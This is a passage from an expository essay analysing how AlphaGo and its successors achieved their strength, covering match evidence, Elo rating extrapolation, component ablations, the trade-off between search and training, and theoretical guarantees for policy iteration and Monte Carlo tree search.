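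The 60 online games are much better evidence that AlphaGo had passed the best humans. However, the calculation treats the games as independent, with the same chance of winning each time, while the opponents varied in strength and some played several times. The 94% is therefore a lower limit on the average win rate against that group in fast games. A professional with hours to think might have done better, and the three slow games against Ke Jie are too few to show whether this is so.

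### Why DeepMind added human games to its ratings

DeepMind calculated its Elo ratings mostly from tournaments between programs, with five seconds per move. These tournaments measure only differences between programs, so the scale needs a link to human players. In 2016 the team set Fan Hui's rating to its published value at the time, 2,908, and added all ten of his games to the tournament without adjusting for their longer thinking times. This gave AlphaGo Fan a rating of 3,140. A lead of 232 points predicts a score of 79%, close to its actual eight wins out of ten.

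DeepMind also included Lee Sedol's match when it calculated the ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They don't say how the bias arises, but an example shows the likely mechanism. Suppose version 1 of a program is exactly as strong as a human champion, version 2 beats version 1 ten times as often as it loses, and version 3 does the same to version 2. Under the Elo formula, version 3 is then rated 800 points above the champion, who would be expected to win about one game in a hundred.

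But versions of one program tend to share their weaknesses. Version 3 may beat version 2 mainly by handling the same kinds of position slightly better, and that advantage may help less against a human who plays differently. The champion might then win far more than one game in a hundred, and only games against humans could show this.

DeepMind's correction is based on 15 games against humans, all played by the two earliest versions of AlphaGo. The resulting ratings were 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. These ratings predict results between the programs well. The 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master implies that Zero would score 87% against Master, and it scored 89% in their match. The top ratings are extrapolations when used to predict results against other opponents, and researchers later built opponents that beat superhuman Go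 programs by exploiting their weaknesses.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in its second game against Lee Sedol. Move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually choose the fourth line or lower, because a shoulder hit on the fifth lets the opponent take a lot of secure territory underneath. Hurley writes in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* that Lee had stepped out to smoke and looked puzzled when he came back and saw the stone.

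After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000. The figure most likely comes from the network that DeepMind had trained to predict human moves. That network also supplied the priors for the search, so the search began with a strong bias against the move AlphaGo eventually chose.

A search can overcome such a bias because the selection rule raises an unvisited move's score as simulations accumulate. Suppose the other moves have settled at an average value of 0.1, with negligible exploration bonuses. With *c* = 5, as in the match with Fan Hui, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a score of 5 × 0.0001 × √*N* after *N* simulations. It gets its first visit when that score passes 0.1, at *N* = 40,000. AlphaGo Fan also evened out its priors before using them, which would have raised one this small by a factor of roughly 3 to 20 and made the first visit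 come sooner. It could run about 1,000 rollouts per second on each processor thread, so even 40,000 simulations took very little time. AlphaGo Lee may have used different settings, but its search was similar.

AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most, so a single visit wasn't enough for it to choose move 37, the shoulder hit. The exploration bonus shrank as visits accumulated, and the move's evaluations had to stay better than those of more natural moves. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo did more than reproduce human habits. It's weaker evidence that the choice came from search rather than intuition, since the evaluations that favoured it came partly from the value network.

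Later computer analysis supports the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, would have made one exchange of moves elsewhere first and then played the same move.

It is less clear whether the move won the game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report calls it the apparent turning point. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Regan disagrees, citing an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and suggests the move's effect was largely psychological. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk thought Lee lost because of mistakes in byo-yomi.

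### Did AlphaGo foresee the result?

Hassabis's claim of foresight goes further, since it implies that AlphaGo expected the stone to matter about a hundred moves later. The game record can show that the stone became useful, and Hurley describes it as a connecting point that decided the game. But the stone could have become useful without AlphaGo having planned how.

Planning the specific outcome would have required predicting about 50 of Lee's replies. DeepMind's best network for AlphaGo Fan predicted the moves of strong amateurs 57% of the time. At that rate, the chance of predicting 50 in a row is less than one in a trillion. Even at 90% per move, it would be about half a percent. Lee's replies also depended on moves AlphaGo hadn't chosen yet.

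In a weaker sense, AlphaGo did look a hundred moves ahead, because its rollouts continued to the end of the game. A stone that tends to help in many different endings would have raised the average rollout result, although the rollout policy was crude. The value network could also have favoured the stone without any search that deep. Either way, AlphaGo would have been estimating that the stone was likely to be useful somewhere, as good professionals also do.

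Hassabis's remarks that day fit this reading. According to the American Go E-Journal, he said AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point of the 211-move game, some 70 moves after the shoulder hit at move 37. If AlphaGo had seen a win when it played that move, its confidence should have risen then. There is also a selection effect, since AlphaGo played about a hundred stones in that game and people remember the one that later looked prophetic. I therefore think the move is strong evidence of good long-range judgement but weak evidence of a long-range plan.

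### Move 78

Lee Sedol also lost the third game, and with it the match. In the fourth game, on 13 March, he had White, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. With move 78, Lee wedged a stone between two black stones in the centre. According to Google's account, this move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The American professional Michael Redmond called it "really brilliant". AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned after move 180.

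Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but detected it only around move 87, according to 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*. He also wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, and Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* explains that he meant the output of its value network. AlphaGo therefore kept rating its position as good for about eight moves after the mistake.

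One explanation is the wedge's low prior. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* suggested that the search had spent few simulations on the wedge before Lee played it. This would explain why AlphaGo allowed the move, but not why it answered badly, because every simulation after the move started with the wedge already on the board. The search must then have underrated White's follow-up moves, or the value network and rollouts must have misjudged the resulting positions, or both.

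The wedge may not have worked against the best defence. In the same thread, apetresc (2016) asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* whether a reply on the neighbouring point would have left White with nothing better than a *ko* (a fight in which the two sides take turns recapturing a single stone) that White would probably have lost. If so, AlphaGo missed a refutation on its next move, though it would have had to look further ahead to see that it worked.

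DeepMind's team first suspected a software fault. David Silver, who led the research, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so they could look for one. They found none, and his colleague Ioannis Antonoglou told Hurley that the only "bug" was Lee's ingenuity.

The same value estimates worked well in the fifth game. Fan's *Game 5*, part of DeepMind's official commentary, puts AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning at 56% after move 26, 76% after move 80 and 92% at move 144. Around move 58, AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die, which looked like another blunder, but its estimate barely changed and it went on to win. Human commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead until close to the end. One game where the estimate was right and one where it was wrong can't show how reliable it was overall, but they do show that a high estimate could be wrong in an unusual position.

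### What professionals learned

Professionals soon began to copy AlphaGo. In Wuzhen, Ke Jie opened the first game by placing a stone on the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. The move was rare among humans but common in AlphaGo's play, according to Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017). Players also adopted AlphaGo's early invasions at that point, underneath an opponent's corner stone. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) found that these experiments hadn't yet brought consistent wins, perhaps because people didn't know how to follow them up.

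Some professionals thought they were already learning from the match. Hassabis's account of the Seoul games quotes two Korean commentators. Song Taegon said people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad, and Kim Seongryong said he felt like a better player after a single week.

AlphaGo Zero's training suggests that there was more to learn about Go than professionals knew. Silver and colleagues report that the program, trained without any human games, rediscovered common corner sequences from professional play and later came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known. After 47 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, but it later switched to a new variation.

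None of this measures whether professionals made better decisions. To measure that, a stronger program would have to judge their moves from before and after AlphaGo. Even then, a player who had only memorised the openings the program rates highest would score better without understanding them.

### Why a win doesn't identify its cause

Each match against a human tested the whole program. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks, better training data for its value network and faster hardware than AlphaGo Fan, so its better results can't be credited to any one of these. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee using a twelfth as many TPUs, so extra hardware wasn't the reason, but its network, training and search had all changed. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, a much more similar program, 89–11. This suggests that it gained from dropping human games, hand-designed inputs and rollouts, but doesn't show how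 much each change contributed.

The matches are also weak evidence about general planning, because they all used the same board and almost the same rules. When DeepMind gave weaker programs a head start of four free stones, it kept White's usual 7.5 extra points, which players normally drop in such games. It did so because the value network had trained only on games with 7.5 points. AlphaGo Fan still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen, two of the best commercial programs.

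To find out which part of the system makes it strong, researchers have to remove a part and measure how much weaker the system plays. DeepMind did this when it rated AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which plays without search, at 3,055 Elo, a little below AlphaGo Fan.

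## Experiments that remove the search or change the network

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had already run similar experiments on AlphaGo Fan for their 2016 paper. They built six reduced versions of the program and played them against each other, the full program and five older Go programs. Every version of AlphaGo had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, so their ratings are lower than that of the distributed program that beat Fan Hui.

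### What the 2016 component test found

| Version | Source of the priors | Position evaluation | Elo | Score against the full program (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full program | Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | |
| No value network | Policy network | Rollouts | 2,416 | 5% (4–7%) |
| No rollouts | Policy network | Value network | 2,177 | 1% (0–5%) |
| No policy network | Pattern policy | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 | 0% (0–4%) |
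| Value network only | Pattern policy | Value network | 1,655 | 0% (0–19%) |
| Policy network, no search | Policy network | None | 1,517 | 0% (0–19%) |
| Rollouts only | Pattern policy | Rollouts | 1,457 | 0% (0–8%) |

The versions without a policy network took their priors from a much simpler policy that scored moves by small local patterns of stones. The full program used this pattern policy only until the policy network had finished its calculation. When DeepMind removed one of the networks, it also gave all eight GPUs to the other. Both choices reduced the loss of strength, so the table probably understates how much each network mattered.

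The drops range from 474 to 813 points, but each component's contribution depends on the others. Replacing the pattern policy with the policy network added 522 points when only the value network evaluated positions, 959 when only rollouts did, and 813 when the program used both. The gain from search also depended on the quality of the evaluations it averaged. Search added 660 points to the policy network's 1,517 when it relied on the value network, 899 when it relied on rollouts, and 1,373 when it used both.

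Some of the results support the intuition explanation. The policy network without search won 78% of its games against the rollouts-only version, although that version searched for five seconds per move and the network evaluated each position only once. This was also the weaker of DeepMind's two policy networks. The stronger one, which had been improved through self-play, won more than 80% of its games against the weaker one, which corresponds to about 240 extra points. Without any search, the stronger network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network trained only on human games won 11% of its games against Pachi. Even with the extra 240 points, the policy network without search would have been more than 1,100 points behind the full program.

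The no-search version played the move to which the policy network gave the highest probability, so it used neither the value network nor the rollouts. A program can use a value network without building a tree, by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best result, but DeepMind's test included no such player. The 1,373 points therefore measure the combined effect of searching and evaluating positions.

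DeepMind also varied the hardware while keeping the networks fixed and giving the program two seconds per move. With a single search thread, which explores one line at a time, it had a rating of 2,203. A second thread added 190 points, while going from 16 threads to 32 added 89. The largest distributed version, with 64 threads and 280 GPUs, reached 3,168, only 28 points above the version with 176 GPUs. Strength kept rising with more search, as the search explanation predicts, but with diminishing returns.

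### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

In the 2017 tournament, AlphaGo Zero's raw network evaluated each position once and played the move with the highest probability. The other programs had five seconds per move. The last column below comes from applying the Elo formula to Silver and colleagues' published ratings.

| Program | Elo | Expected score of AlphaGo Zero's raw network |
| --- | --- | --- |
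| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 1 win in 210,000 games |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1 win in 32,000 games |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1.9% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 | |

The gap of 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero with and without search is the strongest evidence for the search explanation. But the rating formula predicts that the raw network, without search, would score 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs. In two years, DeepMind had trained a network that could play nearly as well with one evaluation of the board as AlphaGo Fan did with its networks and search together. The formula even predicts that the raw network would score 70% against Fan Hui, whose rating DeepMind had set at 2,908.

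### Why the largest gaps are uncertain

A match can measure the rating gap between two players only if the weaker one sometimes wins. A hundred straight wins imply a gap of at least about 570 points, by the 95% intervals used for the match results, but would fit a gap of 5,000 just as well. Rating players further apart requires adding up the gaps along a chain of players of intermediate strength. From the raw network to AlphaGo Zero, the gaps are 89 points to AlphaGo Fan, then 595 to AlphaGo Lee, 1,119 to AlphaGo Master and 327 to AlphaGo Zero.

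The third step is the least reliable. With a gap of 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee would beat AlphaGo Master about once in 630 games, so unless the two played thousands of games, their direct results include at most a handful of wins for AlphaGo Lee. If one side wins every game, the results put no upper limit on the gap. The Bayesian method DeepMind used then gives a finite number only because it starts from an assumption about how large gaps tend to be. If the total gap is off by 200 points, the raw network would win one game in 67,000 or one in 670,000, depending on the direction of the error.

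Adding up Elo gaps also assumes that strength is *transitive*: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more reliably. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this assumption fails so badly that Elo ratings carry no information.

Ratings also mispredicted a result in DeepMind's component test, though less severely. The version without a policy network was rated 560 points above the policy network without search, which predicts a score of 96%, but it scored 52% in roughly 35 games between them. Yet against the commercial program Crazy Stone, the version without a policy network scored 80% and the policy network without search scored 8%. A single rating can't capture the different weaknesses of a raw network and a search program.

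To rate the chess program he had trained on eight GPUs, Braun played it against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, with a fixed limit on how many positions Stockfish could examine.

| Searches per move | None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elo | 1,658 | 2,456 | 2,925 | 3,114 | 3,251 |

Search added 1,593 points in total, and half of that came from the first 100 searches. Stockfish isn't related to Braun's program, so self-play bias can't explain the gap. The results still depended on the opponent. With 100 searches per move, the program's rating was 2,328 against one Stockfish setting and 2,456 against a stronger one, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Since changing one opponent's setting moved the rating by 128 points, the details of an extrapolation over 2,130 points deserve little trust. However, a large gap has now appeared in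 two games, measured in two ways, so its existence is not in doubt.

### What a better network is worth

DeepMind also changed the network while keeping the search the same. AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks with plain layers, while AlphaGo Zero had one combined network with residual blocks. To find out which difference mattered, DeepMind trained four networks, one for each combination, on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. It then gave each network AlphaGo Zero's search and five seconds per move.

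Using residual blocks raised the Elo rating by over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks raised it by about another 600. Together, these gains are more than half as large as the gain from adding search to AlphaGo Zero's raw network. Combining the networks helped partly because one calculation replaced two, which left time for more simulations. Silver and colleagues think it helped more by making the network find internal features that served both tasks. All four players learned from the same games, so self-play bias may inflate these numbers too.

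A more accurate network can make a weaker program if it is slower, because at a fixed thinking time it leaves less of the hardware's capacity for search. The slow, more accurate policy network won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's own network when both played without search, but only 5% inside AlphaGo's search. When it evaluated one orientation of the board instead of eight, it took about 7 milliseconds per position and won 67% of games without search and 55% with it.

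### Why a weaker player guided the search better

AlphaGo Fan took its priors from the network that imitated human players, although the self-play network played better. Silver and colleagues' explanation is that humans consider a varied range of good moves. This explanation is consistent with how the search uses priors to choose which moves to explore.

The calculation for move 37 showed how long a move with a low prior can wait for its first visit. In general, if *P* is the move's prior and the other moves have settled at an average value higher by some margin *g*, the wait is about

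*N* = (*g* / (*c* · *P*))²

simulations. The wait grows with the inverse square of the prior. With *c* = 5 and a margin of 0.1, a move with a prior of 1% gets a visit after 4 simulations, and a move with a prior of 0.1% after 400.

At the root, 400 simulations is not many, but most positions in the tree get only a small share of the simulations. A few moves down a line, a search may pass through a position a hundred times and never try the reply with the 0.1% prior. If that reply is the refutation, the search will misjudge the whole line. A policy that concentrates on one move is fine for playing without search, because only its top move counts, but a search guided by that policy will overlook better moves where the top move is wrong.

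AlphaGo Zero partly avoids this problem because its network learned to predict how often a search visited each move. Those counts give some probability to moves other than the most visited one.

### Human games against self-play

DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design, with 20 residual blocks, for three days on human games from the KGS server and compared it with the network from the three-day self-play run. On a separate collection of professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network and 51.3% for the network from the 40-day run. But when the human-trained and three-day self-taught networks both played with search, the self-taught one overtook the other within the first 24 hours of self-play training.

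Move-prediction accuracy measures how often a network chooses the same move as a human professional, so a network is marked wrong even when its move is better. Accuracy is still a useful guide to strength among networks that learn from human games. The 2016 paper reports that small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength. This relationship does not hold between networks that learned from different sources of moves.

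The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from human play being worse. The self-play run produced 4.9 million games, about 30 times as many as the KGS collection, and a human collection of that size might have narrowed the gap. The self-play training targets also gave a probability for every move, whereas a human game records only the move played.

The preprint of the AlphaGo Zero paper contradicts itself about which network was better at predicting who wins. In the text, Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the outcome of professional games. Their table shows the opposite, with an average squared error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-taught one. Rating every position as even would give an error of 0.25. The table is more likely to be right, because the next sentence of the text refers back to the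 human-trained network's "higher move prediction accuracy", so the sentence about outcomes was probably meant to be about moves.

If the table is right, the self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting whether they would win. This fits the intuition explanation, since the network's judgement carried over to games by players it had never learned from.

### Search during training and search during play

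AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays without search, but it learned from about 7 trillion search simulations over the 40-day run, assuming 150 moves per game. Its rating shows the effect of removing search from play while keeping it in training. Comparing the 2016 and 2017 ratings roughly separates the role of search in play from its role in training.

| | No search during play | Search during play |
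| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy trained without search | 1,517 (AlphaGo Fan's policy network) | 2,890 (AlphaGo Fan on one machine) |
| Policy trained with search | 3,055 (AlphaGo Zero's raw network) | 5,185 (AlphaGo Zero) |

In the first column, the raw network gained 1,538 points. This gain can't all be attributed to search in training, because AlphaGo Zero's network was also much larger, used the better design and learned from far more positions. A test that isolated the effect of search would switch it on and off in a single system.

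Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). MuZero is a DeepMind successor to AlphaZero that isn't given the rules and searches with a learned model of the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero's training as the same kind of loop, in which search improves the training targets and training improves later searches.

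In most of the environments tested, search helped mainly by producing good targets for the policy and more informative training data. Simple, shallow searches often did as well as complex ones. Search at test time improved performance in unfamiliar situations only slightly, and only when the learned model was very accurate.

These results seem to contradict AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gap, but differences in the settings probably explain this. AlphaGo Zero searched with the exact rules of Go, so looking further ahead never led it into positions that could not occur. In Go, overlooking a single reply can also lose the game, and search is good at finding such replies. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. Their work is good evidence that search can matter a great deal in training and little in play, but it doesn't show that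 this was true of AlphaGo.

### How much of the search's help stays in the network

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues tested how much of what a network learns from search remains when the search is removed. They used a crossed experiment, which varies one feature independently in training and in testing.

The feature was a hand-written tactical aid at the root of the search tree, not the search itself. It detected moves a player must not miss. In Go, these were captures and rescues of groups with only one empty neighbouring point left. In Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row, they were moves that completed or blocked a line. A "soft" version of the aid raised the priors of such moves, and a "forced" version limited the search to them when any existed. The network never received the aid's output, so it could learn from the aid only through the search results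 and the games that followed.

Li and colleagues trained networks in groups of three, one without the aid, one with the soft aid and one with the forced aid. The networks in each group started from identical weights. They measured how often each program found a correct defence in positions that required one. Every test used a search of 32 simulations, with the aid either off or on.

| Aid in training | Aid in testing | Correct defences, Gomoku | Correct defences, Go |
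| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Soft | Off | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Forced | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| None | Forced | 100% | 99.4% |
| Forced | Forced | 100% | 99.6% |

When both Go programs were tested without the aid, the one trained without it defended correctly in 0.6% of positions and the one trained with the forced aid did so in 33.8%, so the difference has to be in the weights. In the Go networks, the average probability of a correct tactical move rose from 0.3% to 24%.

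The results near 100% are almost guaranteed, since the forced aid allows only moves that produce them, but they are still useful as a reference. The usual test of an improvement compares a program that never has it with one that always does. In Go, that comparison gives a gain of about 99 points. The network had absorbed 33 of them, and the other two thirds disappeared when the aid was removed.

Subtracting a network's score without the aid from its score with it also doesn't isolate what the network learned. Switching the aid on added 98.8 points for the network trained without it but only 65.8 for the network trained with it, which had already learned some of the answers. Researchers would therefore have to train a comparable network without search to separate what search adds from what the network knows in AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gap.

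In a separate Gomoku test with one set of networks, the program trained with the forced aid found 47 of 271 defences in familiar shapes, and the program trained without it found none. In 1,500 positions with new shapes, the program trained with the aid found 67 defences and the other found 48. The network seems to have learned particular patterns rather than the rule that a threat needs an answer. This is evidence against a general ability to plan, at least in networks with so little training.

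Each Gomoku network trained on about 3,200 games and each Go network on about 1,300, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. The Go networks were also small, with 4 residual blocks to AlphaGo Zero's 20, and Li and colleagues call their Go program a very weak player. They trained three sets of networks for each game, too few to estimate how much the results vary between runs. A strong program trained on thousands of times more games may well absorb a much larger share. The experiment's main contribution is its method, which can be repeated with small networks.

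Li and colleagues describe two ways the aid could have taught the network, but they didn't separate them. The aid changed the search's recommendation in a given position, and it changed which positions came up later in the game. Other work suggests that the choice of positions matters in itself. Go-Exploit, a variant of AlphaZero, starts self-play games from saved positions instead of always from the beginning. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), it learned more from each training sample than AlphaZero and became stronger in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search is useful partly because it produces more informative data.

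### Exchanging training for search

If training can store the results of search, more training should make up for less search during play. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo, a fixed reference point that nobody has for Go.

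Every network had trained with searches of 64 positions per move. Jones then tested snapshots of the networks trained on the 9 by 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. A tree of one position contains only the current board, so the network in effect plays without search. Larger trees made the same snapshot substantially stronger. With ten times as much training compute, a network needed about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength, and this held down to a tree of one position.

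If a program needs a tree of 225 positions to reach some level, it would need about 15 with 10 times the training and no search with 100 times the training. Whether the extra training saves compute overall depends on how many moves the program will play. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of play, raising it tenfold would use as much as another nine million moves and save 14/15 of the compute for each later move. The extra training would therefore save compute overall after about 9.6 million moves.

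Jones had assumed that compute in play was much "cheaper" than compute in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search during play has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve the network on every position that might come up.

Most of the "training" in this exchange is itself search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a study of AlphaZero programs for Connect Four and the five-in-a-row game Pentago, calculates training compute as

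*C* = *S* · *T* · *F* · *D*

where *S* is the number of training steps, *T* the simulations per move, *F* the cost of one network evaluation and *D* the number of new positions per training step. The formula omits the cost of adjusting the weights, because generating the games costs far more. Jones's exchange rate is therefore largely a rate between searching in advance and searching during the game.

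The Hex numbers also allow a rough comparison with AlphaGo Zero. In Hex, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points over most of the range, and fifteen times the search added the same, or about 128 points per doubling of search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds during self-play. At that speed, it could run about 20,000 in the five seconds it had per move in the tournament, which is a little over 14 doublings from a single evaluation. Its 2,130-point gap works out at about 149 points per doubling. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 2,130 figure is so uncertain, but it suggests that the gap isn't peculiar to Go.

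Jones's rate also gives an estimate of how much extra training would replace search. A factor of 20,000 is 15^3.66, so the raw network would need about 10^3.66, or roughly 4,500, times as much training to match AlphaGo Zero with search. Repeating the 40-day run 4,500 times on the same hardware would take nearly 500 years.

That figure extrapolates far beyond Jones's measurements, which came from 9 by 9 Hex with trees of up to 512 positions. In Connect Four and Pentago, the strength of a network of a given size also levelled off as training continued. A raw network that matched AlphaGo Zero would probably have to be much larger as well as better trained. Each evaluation would then take more computation, which would offset some of the savings from removing the search.

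## What the mathematics guarantees about search and self-play

The experiments show that search made AlphaGo's networks much stronger, but they don't explain why a program that imitates its own search should keep improving rather than reinforce its own mistakes. A method that mathematicians worked out in the 1950s provides part of the explanation, and the proof that it works also shows what AlphaGo Zero lacked for a full guarantee of improvement.

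### Policy iteration

*Policy iteration* alternates between two steps. The evaluation step computes the value *v*^*p*(*s*) of every position under the current policy *p*. The improvement step then makes a new policy *p*′ that plays the best move according to those values:

*p*′(*s*) = the legal move *a* with the highest −*v*^*p*(*f*(*s*, *a*)).

The next round evaluates *p*′, improves it, and so on.

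If one player switches to *p*′ while the opponent keeps playing *p*, a standard theorem guarantees that the switching player does at least as well as before from every position. Replacing one move with a better-valued one can't lower the player's expected result, and the same argument applies at each later turn. The theorem covers only games against *p*, so *p*′ could still do worse than *p* against a different opponent.

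When a game has a maximum length, exact policy iteration has a stronger guarantee of reaching perfect play in at most that many rounds. After one round, the program plays perfectly in every position where the game can last at most one more move, because it only has to compare final results. The next evaluation gives those positions their exact values, so after two rounds it also plays perfectly with at most two moves left. Each round extends perfect play back by one move. DeepMind capped self-play games at 722 moves, so exact policy iteration would need at most 722 rounds.

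Nobody can run policy iteration exactly on Go's 10^170 positions. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an approximation of its two steps, policy improvement and policy evaluation. The search improves the policy because its visit counts usually favour much stronger moves than the network's priors. To evaluate the improved policy, the program plays whole games against itself using the search and records who wins. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the visit counts and the winners.

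The improvement step needs accurate values from the evaluation step, but Trudeau and Bowling point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that the two also conflict. Random moves in self-play improve the network's value estimates by exposing it to more kinds of position, but the game results then reflect weaker play.

### The same idea in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method, which they called *Expert Iteration*, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow "expert", a tree search, finds good moves in particular positions. A fast "apprentice", a neural network, learns to imitate the expert and then guides the expert's next searches. The first version of their paper appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper to a journal but before the journal published it.

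Their experiments on a 9 by 9 Hex board tested the two halves of the loop separately. They first trained a network on about 400,000 moves chosen by a plain search with 10,000 simulations. Playing without search, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so it kept almost all of that search's playing strength.

With the network guiding it, the search won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but doubling the plain search's simulations only gave it a 56% win rate against the original. The network's guidance therefore improved play far more than spending the same extra time on plain search.

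Expert Iteration also learned faster than the policy gradient method from AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage when both started from the same network. Networks alone from late in training beat complete search programs from earlier in training. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, with each program using 10,000 simulations. Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

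Another test compared a network trained to predict only the search's chosen move with one trained, like AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the share of visits each move received. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training on visit shares penalises the network less for confusing two almost equally good moves, so it can focus more on moves that matter.

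### What tree search achieves with unlimited time

The best-known guarantee for Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, ten years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced a version called UCT. It has no networks and picks moves by

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)),

where *N*(*s*) counts the visits to the position and *N*(*s*, *a*) those to the move. The rule comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others.

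"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" proves as its main theorem that, in a one-player problem of limited length, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. The search averages the results of its simulations, and this average approaches the value of perfect play because the simulations concentrate on the best moves, whose results then make up almost all of the average.

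The UCT proof wrongly treats certain random quantities as independent, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The results at one position depend on choices further down the tree, and those choices depend on earlier results. Shah and colleagues repaired the theorem by using a bonus that grows with a power of the total number of visits, while UCT's grows only with the logarithm. They note that AlphaGo Zero's bonus has a similar form to theirs. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) repeats the criticism and cites later convergence results for bonuses of this kind.

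Shah and colleagues also bound the error after a finite search. If the values at the edge of the tree are wrong by at most ε₀, then after *n* simulations the estimate at the root is wrong by at most about

δ · ε₀ + constant / √*n*,

with δ below 1. A search can therefore produce better values than the ones it starts from, which is what AlphaGo Zero's training needs. However, δ is below 1 because their setting discounts later rewards. Go has no discounting, so the bound doesn't carry over to it directly.

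### How slow the worst case is

A guarantee in the limit is of little use for judging AlphaGo Zero's training searches, which ran 1,600 simulations each. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem on which UCT takes extremely long to find the best line. At each of *D* steps, the player either stops and collects a reward or continues. With *D* = 20, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0. A player who continues all 20 times gets 1. UCT is slow to find this line because continuing looks worse than stopping at every step until the last.

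Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended it to AlphaGo's selection rule. Before the search first reaches the reward of 1, the visits to neighbouring positions on the best line must satisfy

visits to a position ≥ (visits to the next position / (*c* · *D*))².

Here *c* is the exploration constant times the prior, and the proof sets the prior to 1/2 for both choices. With *c* = 2 and *D* = 20, the position eight steps in needs at least 4,096 visits. The position before it needs more than 10,000, and the three before that, going backward, need about 69,000, 3 million and 5 billion. The starting position needs more than 10^100 simulations. (Orseau and Munos print a larger figure, apparently because they used a natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm in their formula.) Trying every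 line in a tree of 20 two-way choices takes only about a million simulations.

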